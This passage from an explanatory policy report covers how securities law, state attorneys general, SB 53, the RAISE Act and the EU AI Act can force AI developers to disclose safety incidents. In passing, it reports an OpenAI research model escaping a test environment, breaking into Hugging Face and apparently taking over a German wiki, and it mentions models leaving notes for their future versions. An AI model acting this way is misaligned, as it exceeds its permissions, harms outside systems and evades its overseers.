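Plaintiffs would have a harder time suing over a statement about what Anthropic expects. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion is not false just because it turns out to be wrong. But it can mislead if the company leaves out facts about how it formed the opinion that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. For instance, if Anthropic's staff had disagreed strongly about whether the company had met the threshold, a plaintiff could argue that investors needed to know. Congress gave companies extra protection for forecasts in 1995, but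 not for those made in an initial public offering.

Section 11 also becomes harder to use over time. In *Slack v. Pirani* (2023), the Supreme Court held that buyers must trace their shares to the registration statement they challenge. Once early investors and employees begin selling unregistered shares on the same exchange, later buyers can rarely prove which kind they bought.

Those buyers can instead sue for fraud under the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which also covers later reports and public statements. They must prove that the company deceived them knowingly or recklessly. Silence is usually not enough, because the Supreme Court unanimously held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that the rule's ban on misleading statements covers half-truths but not pure omissions. Investors will therefore struggle to sue a developer for fraud over a model that escaped from a test environment if the developer said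 nothing about its test environments. A claim that they were secure would give both investors and the FTC a much better case.

Shareholder lawsuits are a slow way to obtain documents. Since 1995, shareholders who sue have normally been unable to demand a company's records through discovery until a judge decides that their complaint is strong enough to proceed. They therefore have to find evidence of wrongdoing elsewhere first, and they often get it from journalists, former employees or government investigations.

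Shareholders may get around part of this problem because Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where they can ask to inspect some of a company's records if they have a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected misconduct. Boeing's shareholders did this after two 737 MAX airliners crashed. They learned that no board committee had been responsible for airplane safety, and in 2021 a judge allowed their lawsuit against the directors to proceed. A shareholder in Anthropic could try this to find out what its board knew about an escaped model. But in March 2025 Delaware narrowed the right mostly to formal records, such as board minutes, so engineers' messages would be much harder to get.

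### The four-day rule for cybersecurity incidents

Since December 2023, public companies have had to report a material cybersecurity incident on Form 8-K within four business days. The deadline runs from the day the company decides the incident is material, and it must make that decision without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident. A developer that discovered the theft of its model weights on a Monday, and concluded the following Monday that the theft was material, would have to report it by that Friday. It would have to describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect, but could leave out technical details that would interfere with its response. The attorney general can allow a delay if disclosure would seriously threaten national security or public safety.

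The rule fits a theft of weights well, but it would probably not have covered the Hugging Face break-in even if OpenAI had been a public company. It defines an incident as an unauthorized event that endangers the company's own information systems or the data on them. OpenAI could have been required to report the escape only if it had also put OpenAI's own data at risk and been material to its investors.

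No similar deadline applies when a company crosses a safety threshold. The events that require a Form 8-K do not include a determination that AI is accelerating a company's research. Anthropic disclosed its determination in a prospectus that it had to keep accurate until the sale. If it crosses another threshold in 2027, it may be able to wait for its next regular report.

### Who controls the SEC

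The President nominates the SEC's five commissioners, and no more than three can belong to the same party. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the President can probably also fire them. The last Democrat, Caroline Crenshaw, left in January 2026, which gave three Republicans sole control. From January 2027 the new Democratic majority in the Senate can block nominees, but it cannot make the commissioners investigate anyone.

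SEC investigators can subpoena documents and testimony once they have a formal order of investigation. For about 15 years the agency's enforcement director could approve these orders, but in March 2025 the commissioners took that power back. Political appointees must now approve an order before the staff can compel any developer to answer. Supporters think this prevents broad searches for wrongdoing without specific grounds for suspicion. It also makes it easier to protect a favored company, because the commissioners can refuse an order without publicly explaining why.

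The SEC has also given up an ambitious case about security disclosures. In 2023 it accused SolarWinds, whose software Russian hackers had used to reach government networks, of misleading investors about its security. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024, and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025. A developer that exaggerates how well it protects its model weights probably has less to fear from the SEC now than in 2023, though its shareholders could still sue.

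A hostile administration has limited power to stop a company from going public. Under the 1933 law, a registration statement takes effect automatically after 20 days unless the SEC intervenes. Companies normally waive this deadline so they can finish the staff's review and choose when to go public, as Anthropic did on the cover of its S-1. If the SEC had refused to act, Anthropic could have withdrawn the waiver and waited 20 days. To block the sale, the agency would have had to start a formal proceeding and show that the filing was deficient. The registration took effect on November 18 despite Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

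Investors could also learn less if companies reported every six months instead of every quarter, as President Trump called for in September 2025. The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, said the agency would propose the change. He and other supporters argue that quarterly reports are expensive and encourage short-term thinking. If an AI developer discovered a serious problem in February 2027 that it didn't have to report immediately, it would normally update investors by mid-May. On a six-month schedule, it could probably wait until August.

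The same month, the SEC announced that it would no longer delay a company's offering on the grounds that the company requires shareholders to arbitrate their claims. Crenshaw dissented. Companies usually combine such a requirement with a ban on class actions, in which many shareholders sue together. Few people would bring a complicated securities claim alone over a handful of shares, so the combination could stop most lawsuits. Because arbitration is private, it could also keep any documents out of public view.

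Anthropic would have trouble adopting a mandatory arbitration clause because Delaware, where it is incorporated, amended its corporate law in 2025 to require that shareholders be able to bring such claims in at least one court in the state. Companies might argue that federal arbitration law overrides this requirement, and a developer incorporated in another state might not face it.

For now, securities law depends less on the party in power than most federal tools do, because shareholders can sue without the SEC's permission and the commissioners cannot repeal Section 11. People who bought shares in Anthropic's offering generally have one year to sue after discovering a false statement, and no more than three years after the offering. The final deadline is in November 2029, ten months into the next President's term.

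## The multistate subpoena to OpenAI and other demands from outside Washington

On June 12, 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of a reported 42 attorneys general. An attorney general is a state's chief lawyer, usually elected, and the President cannot fire one. They can demand a company's records under consumer protection laws that are much older than AI. California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws that require frontier developers to report serious incidents. President Trump has been trying to override some state AI laws since December 2025.

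### Which states took part

The subpoena followed a December 2025 letter in which 42 attorneys general warned 13 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, about chatbots that had allegedly encouraged suicide and violence. They wanted safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings, and asked the companies to commit to changes by January 16, 2026. The Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) lists signers from 38 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Two Republicans and two Democrats led the group, which did not include California or Texas.

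*42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) describes the coalition behind the subpoena as the same one. That is plausible, but no attorney general appears to have published a list of its members. A dozen offices had not answered the Associated Press's questions when it published *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as its IPO looms* (Condon, 2026) the next day. If the membership is the same, the figure of 42 states is slightly too high.

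Attorneys general then took two further steps against OpenAI in smaller groups.

| Date | Action | Who took part | Party |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Letter to 13 AI companies | 38 states, the District of Columbia and three territories | Both |
| June 12, 2026 | Subpoena to OpenAI | Reportedly 42 attorneys general, led by New York | Both, if the members are the same |
| August 3, 2026 | Letter to OpenAI about Hugging Face | 15 states, led by Iowa | Republican |
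| October 14, 2026 | Eight lawsuits against OpenAI | Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia | Seven Republicans and one Democrat |

Only Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa and Montana are on all three of the known lists.

The June subpoena is mostly about ChatGPT's users. It covers advertising, methods of keeping people engaged, health data, and the treatment of children and older people, according to Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (2026). Harvey says it also covers "sycophancy", a chatbot's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Reuters' source also mentioned "deep learning models" and internal policies, so some of the questions may concern how OpenAI builds and tests its models. OpenAI said it would respond "constructively". It will have to tell investors about the investigation if the company goes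 public and the investigation is material.

### Alabama's sixteen requests

In the August letter about the Hugging Face break-in, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues asked OpenAI to pause tests that push its models toward advanced hacking until it could run them safely. They also told the company to preserve 11 categories of records and warned that a court could penalize it for losing them.

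Alabama then turned the letter into a legal demand by issuing a subpoena on August 20 with a deadline of September 14, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI who raised a safety concern*. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) contains 16 requests. OpenAI must hand over all materials about the unreleased model involved in the break-in, and all documents about any other case in which its models entered a computer system without authorization. Another request covers notes that models left for future versions of themselves.

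Alabama sent these requests before Reuters revealed the takeover of the German wiki, but its questions were broad enough to cover it. A one-off demand can therefore uncover an incident that no outsider has heard of, provided another incident gives officials a reason to ask. Alabama's subpoena, like Jordan's to OpenAI, is continuing.

Alabama wants the name of every employee who has ever raised a concern about the safety or security of model testing. The names would help investigators find witnesses, and the August letter had told OpenAI not to punish whistleblowers. But engineers may hesitate to put concerns in writing if they expect a state official to learn their names. Alabama could have asked for the complaints first, with the names removed.

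Neither side appears to have said publicly what OpenAI handed over. Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, leaves office in January 2027, and his successor can enforce the subpoena, narrow it or drop it.

### How a company can fight a state subpoena

Every state has a law against deceptive business practices, and most let the attorney general demand records before suing. Alabama Attorney General Marshall said he wanted to find out whether OpenAI's failure to ensure the safety of its products broke Alabama's law (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). State courts generally apply tests to these demands much like those in *Morton Salt*, which are easy for an attorney general to pass.

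Most companies negotiate with the attorney general. A company that cannot get better terms can ask a state judge to cancel or narrow the subpoena, though in New York it must first ask the attorney general to withdraw or change the demand. A company can also refuse to comply and wait for the attorney general to go to court.

OpenAI's best objection to Alabama's subpoena may be that much of it has little to do with Alabama. The company is in San Francisco, and The Next Web points out that none of the 16 requests mentions Alabama's residents. A court would probably let the state ask what OpenAI told Alabama customers about safety and whether those statements were true, but it might not let the state demand every document about a research model that nobody in Alabama could buy.

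A company can also claim that an attorney general is punishing it for its speech, as Media Matters did successfully against Texas and Missouri. *First Choice* makes it easier to bring some of these claims in federal court. OpenAI would find retaliation as hard to prove against state attorneys general as against the FTC, especially since officials of both parties opened investigations. California's Democratic attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent OpenAI a separate subpoena.

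In a multistate investigation, one state or a small committee usually deals with the company for the whole group. The states agree to keep the documents confidential and share them only with each other. Companies often accept this because they would otherwise have to answer dozens of separate demands. They risk a leak from one of the many offices, or disclosure under a state public-records law that protects confidentiality less than the others, although most such laws protect the files of an open investigation.

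Sharing documents also makes the investigation more durable. If New York dropped the investigation, another state that already had the documents could continue it. The law firm WilmerHale advises AI companies to assess their exposure in states that elected new attorneys general in November, but no single election can replace every attorney general in the coalition.

### Eight lawsuits in eight courts

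The October cases are separate suits in each state's own courts. The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust and then let it reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and help people plan attacks, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Florida had filed the first state lawsuit against OpenAI on June 1. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) accuses the company of "suppressing internal safety warnings".

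If the cases survive early motions to dismiss, the states can use discovery to demand documents and question employees under oath. They would have a reason to look at internal tests, as in an FTC deception case. Iowa accuses OpenAI of failing to warn people properly about ChatGPT, as Opsahl (2026) reported in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*. OpenAI may want to respond with evidence about its own safety work, which would let the states ask for more of that evidence.

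The eight states also want judges to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. Courts seem unlikely to grant this under laws about misleading consumers. But the request could make records about automated AI research relevant to the cases, and those are among the records outsiders most want to see.

New Mexico's case against Meta shows how expensive such a lawsuit can become. The state argued that Meta had told the public its platforms were safe for children when it knew they were not. A jury imposed $375 million in penalties, and a judge later ordered another $567 million in relief. OpenAI will probably argue, as Meta did, that the First Amendment protects what its product shows people. Trials could be years away, and the cases may settle before the public sees any of the documents.

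### California's and New York's reporting laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to publish some information and report the most serious incidents, whether or not an attorney general suspects wrongdoing.

SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue (CalMatters, 2025). Each must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Before releasing a new or substantially changed frontier model, it must also publish a report on the model's abilities, limits and safety assessment results, according to the National Law Review. An analysis for the California Assembly notes that the law sets no standard for these documents and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage the risks. A weak framework is therefore legal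 if it is honest, but a false one violates SB 53 and could also support a consumer protection case.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law, but some differences remain.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
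| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

If a developer confirmed a reportable incident on January 4, 2027, it would have to tell New York by January 7 and California by January 19. New York's attorney general can sue a developer that fails to report or makes false statements.

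The faster deadline does not help if an incident falls outside the law. Arnold and Llerena found that California, New York and Illinois all define a critical safety incident in the same words, so the Hugging Face break-in, which California officials said was not reportable, would probably not be reportable in New York either. Arnold and Llerena also criticize limits on how states may share what developers tell them about internal use of their models. Under those limits, an important finding could stay in an Illinois agency with no national security experience.

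### What the states have received so far

Nobody outside California's government seems to know whether a developer has filed an incident report under SB 53. The Cal OES page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a confidential portal but gives no count of reports. The first annual public summary is not due until 2027. New York has no reports to count yet.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August 10 hearing, said there that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported. If she could not tell, the reports are of little use to legislators so far. There may have been no qualifying incidents, since the definition is so narrow. But by December 2026, a large developer that assesses the risks of internal use should normally have sent at least three quarterly summaries.

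Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend the general approach in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report. They argue that governments know too little about AI to write detailed rules now but cannot safely wait, so a law like SB 53 should make companies produce evidence that officials can check. Some of the report's contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives companies' reports. California has so far trusted companies more than it has checked their claims, and the report still concludes that the state needs to get more information about serious incidents and get better at assessing it.

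Governor Gavin Newsom started to respond in September 2026 by ordering state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after rejecting tougher law* (2026). The vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the Hugging Face incident. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide how much of the order survives.

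### The European Commission's power to investigate models

Unlike California, the European Commission can ask developers follow-up questions. Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, it can require the developer of a general-purpose model to provide its technical documentation and any other information needed to check compliance. If that is not enough, or if the Commission suspects a serious risk across the EU, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through the developer's programming interface or by other means, including access to the source code. The Commission has been able to enforce these powers since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It does not appear to have announced a formal request or evaluation under either article. The powers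 concern models on the European market, so a developer could dispute a demand about a research model it never meant to release. The House Judiciary Committee has subpoenaed American companies' correspondence with European regulators, so anything they tell the Commission may also reach Congress.

### Trump's order against state AI laws

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that he considers too burdensome. He directed the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to list objectionable laws, including any that unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information. He threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws on the list. He also directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules.

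The order did not cancel SB 53. Federal statutes can override state laws, but a President cannot override them by announcing a policy. The FCC, which Congress created to regulate communications, would need authority from Congress to set a standard, and it does not appear to have adopted one. The administration therefore has to persuade judges or legislators to override the state law.

In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. The department does not appear to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act. It could argue that these laws burden interstate commerce, but in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork even though it mostly affected farmers in other states.

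The First Amendment may be a greater threat to the reporting laws. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and policed categories such as hate speech. A developer could argue that being required to publish its views on catastrophic risk is similar. It would have a weaker case against having to report confidentially when an incident happened and what the model did. xAI has made a similar First Amendment argument against another California law, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend that law while the case continued.

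Congress could settle the matter but has repeatedly declined to. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and later that year Republicans failed to add a similar measure to the annual defense bill. As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have overridden the states' AI laws. Any bill not passed by January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats control.

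Even if a federal law overrode SB 53, state attorneys general might still be able to use their subpoenas. Their consumer protection laws apply to every business, and Congress could exempt such general laws from the override. Trump's order also said that his proposed legislation should not override state laws on child safety. The October lawsuits over teenagers therefore look more likely to survive such a law than the duty to report an escaped model.

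### One national rule or independent states?

One argument for a single national rule is that the federal government has intelligence agencies that can judge whether a model threatens national security, while most states have nothing comparable. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who opposed SB 1047, still thinks regulation works better at the federal level. Arnold and Llerena want states to share more information with federal officials, who will often have to act on the most serious risks.

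Companies also complain about having to follow many different laws. This complaint is weaker for incident reports, because three of the largest states use the same definition of an incident. Their deadlines and forms differ, which is a nuisance, but any company developing a frontier model can afford to file three short reports. The complaint is stronger for investigations, because fifty attorneys general could each demand the same million documents, and many of them are ambitious politicians who benefit from suing an unpopular company.

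The main argument for state power is that state attorneys general are independent of the President. After *Slaughter*, he can dismiss FTC commissioners who investigate a company he favors, but he cannot dismiss Letitia James or Brenna Bird, Iowa's Republican attorney general. Bird and her Republican colleagues investigated OpenAI while a Republican President was trying to limit state regulation of AI, which suggests that they do not simply follow the White House. They may still choose targets that suit their own voters, but one official's favoritism matters less when several offices can investigate.

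A national reporting duty could be better than the state laws if it covered near-misses and models in internal use. But if Congress removed the state duties before creating a federal one, only the White House's voluntary arrangements would remain. According to the text of SB 53 that Counsel Stack reproduces, California can accept compliance with a federal reporting standard at least as strict as its own. Congress could therefore spare companies duplicate reports without taking away the states' power to require reporting.
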